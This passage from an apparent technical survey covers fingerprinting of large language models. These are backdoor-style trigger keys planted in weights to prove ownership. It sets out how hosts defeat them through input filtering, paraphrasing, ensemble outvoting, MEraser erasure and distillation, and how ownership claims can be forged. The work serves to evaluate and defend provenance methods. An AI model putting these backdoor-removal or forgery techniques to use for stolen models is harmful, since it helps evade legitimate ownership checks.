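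Fingerprints with no fixed response also test the dilemma. Gloaguen and colleagues train a model to favour certain word sequences when it discusses one subject, and the publisher looks for that statistical pattern. Nasery and colleagues could hide it in only 65% of queries while the model kept 92% of its performance. But it seems to be fragile in the way they predicted. Sun, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of Ownership*, planted a version of it in Qwen2.5 3B and fine-tuned the model separately on four datasets. The fingerprint survived only one. Instructional Fingerprinting survived three, with only one or two of its eight keys still working, under a generous rule that counted one working key as survival.

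Sun's team also tested their own method, PROSE, which survived all four. It trains a model to build its conclusions on particular patterns of meaning when answering questions in one subject, such as mathematics. The publisher then counts those patterns across 100 answers. If this result holds up, a fingerprint can last without a single overconfident response, and the dilemma applies mainly to fixed responses planted by fine-tuning, as in Instructional Fingerprinting. So far, only its designers have tested PROSE, and they did not try the suppression attacks that Nasery's team used.

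A host's filter can suppress the fingerprint, but the fingerprint stays in the weights. If the host later releases the weights or has to hand them over, the publisher can run the model without the filter and detect the fingerprint.

### Recognising or rewriting the key

The host can also screen messages before they reach the model, using a small language model to score how improbable each one is and refusing the most improbable. Users are unlikely to type a scrambled fingerprint key by accident because it looks so unlike an ordinary message, but that difference should also make it easy to filter.

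Nasery and colleagues list Instructional Fingerprinting among the methods with this weakness, but they tested the filter on three other methods. One was MergePrint, which is designed to survive merging. Its keys come from an automated search and also look like gibberish. The filter blocked all of them without lowering benchmark scores.

*Inhibitory Attacks on Backdoor-based Fingerprinting for Large Language Models* (Fu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) provides more direct evidence. It tested a prompting technique that makes the model reason about a request before answering and detects telltale words such as FINGERPRINT. The technique blocked every Instructional Fingerprinting key on Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5 7B.

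One way to counter this is to make the keys look natural. In 2025 Wu, Peng and colleagues proposed Implicit Fingerprint (ImF), whose keys read like ordinary writing tasks, such as a request to summarise a news event in about ten words. The responses are fluent sentences that fit the task. The prompting technique blocked none of ImF's keys. But the publisher still has to look for a fixed response, and Nasery and colleagues suppressed all of ImF's responses while losing about 5% of the model's performance, or just under 10% when the check also accepted close matches.

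A host can also rewrite every message without trying to recognise the key. Sun and colleagues rebuilt Instructional Fingerprinting on Qwen2.5 3B, Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.2 3B. They used a separate language model to paraphrase the incoming keys, or to translate them into French and back. Either method reduced the fingerprint's success rate from 100% to zero on all three models.

Translating the model's answers into French and back had the same effect. This may be partly because the check was strict. The round trip could turn the Japanese word into "hedgehog", and a publisher who accepted that translation might still recognise the model.

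Rewriting every answer would take extra computation and require another capable model. Nasery and colleagues excluded from consideration attacks that rephrase answers with an equally good model, since a host who had such a model would have little reason to use a stolen one. But translation may need a less capable model than the service does. The host may also not need to rewrite anything. When Sun and colleagues instructed the models to begin each answer by advertising the service's name, the success rate fell to zero on the smaller Qwen model and to 62.5% on Llama, but stayed at 100% on the larger Qwen model.

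CTCC, a method by Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), spreads the trigger over several turns of a conversation. The model responds to a relation between the messages, such as a contrast, so the exact wording matters less. In tests by Sun and colleagues, CTCC survived paraphrasing and translation on all three models, and all four rounds of fine-tuning on Qwen2.5 3B. But the publisher could no longer detect it in either 3-billion-parameter model after pruning removed half the weights.

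### Outvoting the fingerprinted model

One model's fingerprint response is unlikely to be produced by any other model. Fu and colleagues exploited this by running three models together, each with a different type of fingerprint, and combining their output.

In one version, the combined system chooses each token mainly from those to which at least two models assign high probability. This usually blocks a fingerprint response that only one model is likely to produce. In tests of each main model's fingerprint, it blocked every key for Instructional Fingerprinting and ImF. It also blocked CTCC completely.

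In the other version, each model writes a full answer and then picks the most probable of the answers written by the other models. The system returns the answer picked most often. This blocked 98% of Instructional Fingerprinting's keys and all of CTCC's, but only 78% of ImF's. ImF's responses look more like normal text, so the other models had more trouble telling them apart from ordinary answers. The natural wording gave ImF no protection against the token-by-token version. Several members of the team had also helped to design ImF.

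The token-by-token system performed at least as well as its best member on average across six benchmarks. The two helper models were versions of Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, which anyone can download, and they were stronger than some of the models they were used to disguise. A host with access to better models has little reason to steal a worse one. These tests don't measure how much quality a host would lose by combining a much stronger stolen model with weaker helpers.

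### Erasing the fingerprint

Blocking leaves the fingerprint in place, and ordinary fine-tuning often does too. MEraser, a removal method by Zhang and colleagues, first trains the model on questions paired with unrelated answers. This disrupts the learned association between key and response, and the host doesn't need to know either one. MEraser then trains the model on sensible pairs to repair the damage to the model. Using 900 examples in total, it reduced the success rate of Instructional Fingerprinting from 100% to 0% on three models.

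The repair was incomplete, judging by perplexity:

| Model | Fingerprinted | After erasure | After repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2 7B | 4.80 | 17.33 | 7.31 |
| Mistral 7B | 4.09 | 15.85 | 6.87 |
| AmberChat 7B | 4.26 | 25.2 | 9.10 |

LLaMA2's perplexity rose about 52%, and AmberChat's more than doubled. Scores on the SciQ science questions and the SuperGLUE language tests fell only slightly, so the model probably remained usable. The paper also gives a second pair of perplexity figures for LLaMA2, 4.62 before and 4.72 after, which would mean almost no damage and can't describe the same run as the 52% rise.

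Instructional Fingerprinting was harder to erase than the other two methods in the study, Chain & Hash and Cai and colleagues' under-trained-token method. Models carrying either of those two fingerprints ended with lower perplexity than they started with. Merging also removed Instructional Fingerprinting in the study and lowered perplexity to about 4, so even there it did less damage than MEraser.

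Zhang and colleagues also trained a single removable add-on on an unmarked base model, then reused it on fingerprinted versions. This erased most of the fingerprints completely, although 37.5% of the under-trained-token method's responses survived. The attack requires an unmarked copy of the base model, which a careful publisher would not release.

Fu and colleagues repeated the full MEraser procedure on Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5 7B. It erased every key for Instructional Fingerprinting, ImF and CTCC, so neither ImF's natural wording nor CTCC's multi-turn triggers protected the learned association. But each type of fingerprint needed different training settings, which are hard to choose without knowing the type. A host without the keys also can't directly test whether the erasure worked.

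Distillation, in which the host trains a new model on the old one's answers, can also remove the fingerprint. Sun and colleagues did this with 1,000 answers from a fingerprinted Qwen2.5 3B, using seven mixtures of mathematical and general questions. None of the Instructional Fingerprinting keys worked on any of the new models, and CTCC also failed every time. Ordinary questions don't trigger the fingerprint response, so it never enters the new model's training data. PROSE, which shows up in ordinary answers about its chosen subject, was detectable once 5% of the questions were mathematical.

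## What does a match prove, and what happens once a key is shown?

A match can give the publisher strong evidence that a suspect model descends from the fingerprinted one, because an unrelated model is very unlikely to answer a scrambled message with the Japanese word for hedgehog. The evidence is weaker for an outsider, who has to trust that the publisher chose the key before seeing the suspect model and that unrelated models would not give the same answer. Showing the outsider the key also reveals it to the host.

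### False claims

Xu and colleagues discuss overclaim, a publisher's false claim to own someone else's model, in an appendix to *Instructional Fingerprinting of Large Language Models*. They consider whether a publisher that releases a fingerprinted model could claim an unrelated model that a rival releases a few months later.

With the full fine-tuning variant, the publisher could falsely claim a rival's model by choosing a generic key. If the key asked for the capital of France and the response was "Paris", almost any model would pass. Xu and colleagues concede that the rival would struggle to refute such a claim, and they want an outside organisation to require unique keys. In a basic check of their own scrambled keys, none of the eleven original models gave the response before fingerprinting.

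The adapter variant is more open to abuse because the claimant supplies everything the check uses except the embedding table. Xu and colleagues consider three cases.

In Case I, the claimant applies their existing adapter to the rival's embedding table. Xu and colleagues say this can't work, because models trained on different text with different tokenisers represent the same key differently. They tried LLaMA2's adapter on GPT-J's embeddings, and it didn't produce the response. This is a single, easy test. The first LLaMA would be a harder one, because it has the same tokeniser as LLaMA2 but isn't derived from it.

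Case II is more serious. The claimant downloads the rival's model and trains a new adapter on it so that the old key works on that model too. The training may also change the embedding table, leaving the claimant with a slightly different version of the rival's model. The claimant can call that version the original and blame the differences on the rival's fine-tuning. Because adapters are private, an outsider can't tell whether this one existed before the rival's release.

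In Case III, the rival has built their model on a public base model. The claimant applies the same trick to that base model, fingerprinting it and then claiming every model descended from it.

### Registration in advance

To prevent this, Xu and colleagues propose that publishers deposit their keys and adapter with a trusted third party when they release a model. Users would ignore claims from anyone who hadn't registered. A false claimant would then have to use the adapter already on file, but a newly trained one would almost certainly contain different numbers. They propose this for both Case II and Case III.

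The argument rules out a substituted adapter, but it doesn't show that the registered adapter would fail on the rival's model. The evidence for that failure is still the GPT-J test. The argument also depends on both publishers having registered. If a developer releases a model without a fingerprint, a claimant could fingerprint a copy, register it and hold the only entry. The third party would therefore have to compare registration dates with public release dates.

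Xu and colleagues also acknowledge that if an adapter leaked from the registry, someone could search for the keys by trying many combinations of embeddings, although this would take a lot of computation. They suggest publishing part of the adapter and keeping the rest private, but don't test this. They also say that setting up a fair and transparent third party is often harder than the verification itself. In the abstract, they write that the method "prevents publisher overclaim", but in the limitations section they make this depend on the third party.

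### Would the original model also pass?

Under Xu and colleagues' adapter check, a model comes from the fingerprinted one if and only if it gives the response to every key with the adapter attached. The original LLaMA2 7B, as Meta released it, is a good test of this rule because it doesn't descend from the fingerprinted copy and so should fail the check.

It would probably pass. The check would combine the original embedding table with the private adapter and the publisher's later layers, which the planting process leaves unchanged. The result would differ from the successfully fingerprinted model only in the changes planting made to the embedding table. In LLaMA2 7B, those changes seem to be very small, judging by the unchanged benchmark scores. The check also works after larger changes to the table, such as those from full fine-tuning on tens of thousands of examples.

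This inference from those scores is open to doubt, because the benchmarks are mostly in English and rarely use the embeddings for the Chinese and Japanese characters in the keys. Planting could have changed those embeddings without affecting any score. The paper's control doesn't rule this out, because it reports the unfingerprinted models only without the adapter, and even the fingerprinted models don't respond without it. Attaching the adapter to the original LLaMA2 and sending it the ten keys would be a quick and direct test.

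*iSeal* (Xiong, Wu and colleagues, 2025) guards against this problem in a related method. It also uses a secret component outside the model, but freezes it before training so that it can't learn to make an unfingerprinted model pass. The F-Adapter lacks this safeguard, since the publisher trains it together with the embeddings. *iSeal* also tests the base models, which score clearly lower than the fingerprinted ones.

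If the original LLaMA2 does pass, a match shows descent from LLaMA2 but not necessarily from the fingerprinted copy. This would be harmless if Meta had released only a fingerprinted version. But anyone who fingerprinted their own copy of LLaMA2 could then claim other people's LLaMA2 derivatives, even if the developers had never seen that copy.

### Several fingerprints in one model

Even when every fingerprint is genuine, a match doesn't show whose fingerprint came first. Xu and colleagues added three fingerprints to LLaMA2 7B in succession, and all three survived fine-tuning. They compare this layering to the MIT License, which lets people modify and relicense software as long as they keep the original notice. Each developer in a chain could add a fingerprint without erasing the earlier ones, so the final model would carry a record of everyone who had contributed.

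That record has no dates, so every developer in the chain could show a perfect match on the final model, and a dishonest one could claim to be the first. Russinovich, Cai and Salem (2024), in *Hey, That's My Model! Introducing Chain & Hash, An LLM Fingerprinting Technique*, propose settling such disputes by checking earlier public versions. Suppose a second developer fine-tunes and fingerprints a publisher's model, and a third party copies the result. The publisher can find their fingerprint in the second developer's model, but the second developer's fingerprint should be absent from the publisher's original.

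This works only if someone kept the earlier versions and can date them. It may also fail for the adapter variant. If the original LLaMA2 would pass with an adapter trained on a later copy, the second developer could appear to find their fingerprint in the publisher's original too.

### The cost of showing a key

Xiong and colleagues point out that a publisher who takes a dispute to court has to present at least one key and its response. The host can then block that key, train the model to forget it, or pass it on to other hosts. A private test may also reveal a key, because the host can record incoming messages and a scrambled key stands out. In *Scalable Fingerprinting of Large Language Models*, Nasery, Hayase and colleagues (2025) therefore advise publishers to assume that, in the worst case, a key becomes public and useless after one test.

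When a publisher using Instructional Fingerprinting shows a host one key, the host can use it to recognise the other nine, because all ten share a response and, in the Dialogue Template, their wording. Xiong and colleagues simulated a host that obtains a single key-response pair and trains the model to forget it. Averaged over three ways of making a model forget, Instructional Fingerprinting's success rate dropped sharply within the first few rounds.

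### Chain & Hash

Russinovich and colleagues designed Chain & Hash mainly to prevent forged claims. A language model answers almost any question, so a dishonest claimant could ask a suspect model a question, record the answer and later present the pair as a fingerprint. Chain & Hash prevents the claimant from choosing the answers freely.

The publisher writes a set of questions, usually ten, and a list of 256 possible responses. They run each question, together with the full set of questions and the list of responses, through a hash function. The hash function turns any text into a fixed-length number that is easy to recompute but practically impossible to control. The last byte of that number selects one of the 256 responses, and the publisher trains the model to give that response to the question. Changing any question changes the assigned responses for the whole set. Anyone who has the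 questions and the list can repeat the calculation and check that the publisher followed the rule.

The chance of guessing all ten responses is at most 1 in 256¹⁰. But Russinovich and colleagues accept a claim when as few as two of the ten are correct, so that a damaged fingerprint can still be recognized. They estimate that an unrelated model has about a 1 in 22,000 chance of passing. That estimate is for one set of questions, and a forger can try many sets until the model passes one.

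Suppose the forger finds questions that a model already answers with phrases from the list, which includes "Sure" and "Absolutely". They can then combine these questions in different sets of ten. Each new set gives new hashes, and each assigned response has a 1 in 256 chance of being the one the model really gives. The chance of at least two matches is

1 − (255/256)¹⁰ − 10 · (1/256) · (255/256)⁹ ≈ 0.00067,

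or about 1 in 1,500. An ordinary computer can test that many sets almost instantly, without sending the model any more questions. By this calculation, the hash alone doesn't prevent forgery at the two-answer threshold. Requiring more correct answers would help, but a publisher would then miss more copies with damaged fingerprints. The publisher could instead publish a hash of the question set when releasing the model. This would prove that the set existed by then without revealing it, though everyone would need to trust the date.

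Chain & Hash holds up well when a host changes the system prompt, the standing instructions it gives a model. Russinovich and colleagues trained the fingerprint with many different system prompts. With random-token questions, the model still gave the assigned responses with over 99% probability when told to talk like a pirate or discuss only the weather. They also planted an Instructional Fingerprinting key in Llama 3 8B Instruct, and an instruction to answer courteously cut the probability of the assigned response to below 4%. A failed match is therefore weak evidence that a model is independent, since a host can cause one by adding a single instruction.

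Disclosure is a bigger problem for Chain & Hash than for the other methods. An outsider needs the full set of questions to check even one response, so a public proof reveals all ten. A publisher could plant several separate sets and reveal one per dispute, but would then need many more fingerprints.

### Thousands of keys

Nasery and colleagues use ordinary English sentences as keys, which are harder to filter than scrambled text. Training a model to answer more than a few hundred such keys with random words damages the model, so they choose responses that are unusual but still make sense. They rank the possible next tokens by probability, skip the top tokens that together account for 80% of the probability, and pick one of the next three at random. For a key about proteins playing a vital role, the response began "as enzymes in the body".

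"Scalable Fingerprinting of Large Language Models" reports planting 24,576 fingerprints in Llama 3.1 8B without a significant drop in its benchmark scores. When the model carried 8,192 fingerprints and was fine-tuned on Alpaca, over 60% survived. A publisher with 8,192 fingerprints could use ten fresh keys in each of about 800 disputes and expect around six matches per dispute if the suspect model had been fine-tuned this way.

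Six matches out of ten may not be enough to convince a sceptic, however. The responses are plausible continuations, so another model might produce some of them by chance. Nasery and colleagues prove an upper limit on the probability of a false match:

exp(−(2/M) · (m − M/k)²)

Here M is the number of keys tested, m is the number of matches required, and k is the number of tokens the publisher picks the response from. With k = 3, requiring six matches out of ten guarantees only that the probability of a false positive is below about 24%. Requiring 60 out of 100 brings it below one in a million. In practice, ten keys separated fingerprinted models fairly well from 14 public models without fingerprints, so the risk is much lower than the limit suggests. But a publisher who wants the mathematical guarantee has to use up more keys in each test.

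A large supply of keys also lets a publisher give each customer a differently fingerprinted copy, to find out whose copy leaked. Customers could try to evade this by pooling their copies and withholding any answer on which the copies differ. Nasery and colleagues counter this by assigning each fingerprint to a random selection of copies, so that any small group of copies will share some fingerprints. They then count the matches for each copy and accuse the one with the most. In a simulation with 2,048 copies and three colluding customers, the method almost always identified one of the three when there were more than 2,048 fingerprints in total, or about 500 per copy.

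The analysis assumes that the group must give an answer when all its models agree on it. A host can prevent that agreement by adding an unrelated model, as Fu and colleagues did when they used other models to outvote a fingerprinted one. The number of fingerprints needed also grows very quickly with the size of the group, although a larger group costs more to run.

Having many keys doesn't prevent false claims. To prevent them, Nasery and colleagues suggest picking each response using a hash with a secret key, an idea borrowed from Chain & Hash. Having many keys also doesn't stop a host from suppressing responses it has never seen. In their later paper on attacks, Nasery and colleagues blocked every tested key from both Chain & Hash and their own method.

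### A secret outside the model

In iSeal, the publisher teaches the model to decode text instead of memorising separate pairs. A registration authority draws a random secret key and uses it to set the weights of a small encoder, which turns ordinary sentences into scrambled strings. The publisher trains the model to recover the sentences, in a format with built-in error correction. In a dispute, a judge encodes a sentence, sends the scrambled string to the suspect model and compares the decoded answer with the original using BLEU, a score for how many words and phrases two texts share, so a few changed words don't prevent a match.

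The judge uses a new sentence for each dispute, so blocking an old one achieves little. Xiong and colleagues report a 100% success rate after the host had trained the model to forget a disclosed pair, and after attacks that deleted, replaced or paraphrased words in the answers. Strings encoded with the wrong secret key never worked, even when the key differed in only one place.

This resistance came with lower scores on SuperGLUE, a set of language tests. LLaMA2 7B's score fell from 59% to 56% and Mistral 7B's from 64% to 55%. The security proof also assumes a linear encoder, which most of the experiments used. Someone who collected enough pairs could in principle solve for a linear encoder, so the protection depends on limiting how many pairs are disclosed. The scrambled strings also don't look like ordinary messages, which may make them easy to filter.

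iSeal also requires an honest judge and an honest registration authority. The authority creates the secret key and chooses the test sentences, so outsiders have to trust it even more than the registry that Xu and colleagues proposed.

### What has persuaded people in practice

The Llama3-V dispute, which ended when the developers withdrew their model, didn't need a registry. Nasery and colleagues credit black-box fingerprinting, but they use the term broadly to mean comparing how models behave, so it doesn't imply that anyone had planted a secret key. Because Llama3-V and the MiniCPM model behind it were both public, other people could examine them without relying on the accuser's word. The developers acted under public pressure, so the case doesn't show what a court would accept.

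A planted fingerprint would be more useful when the original isn't public. In 2024 an anonymous user uploaded miqu-1-70b, which turned out to be a proprietary model its developer had shared privately with early-access users. Outsiders had no official release to compare it with. If each recipient's copy had carried a different fingerprint, the developer could have used it to trace the leak.

The fingerprinted models that Xu's team released are research examples, so they don't show whether a secret key would persuade anyone in a real ownership dispute.
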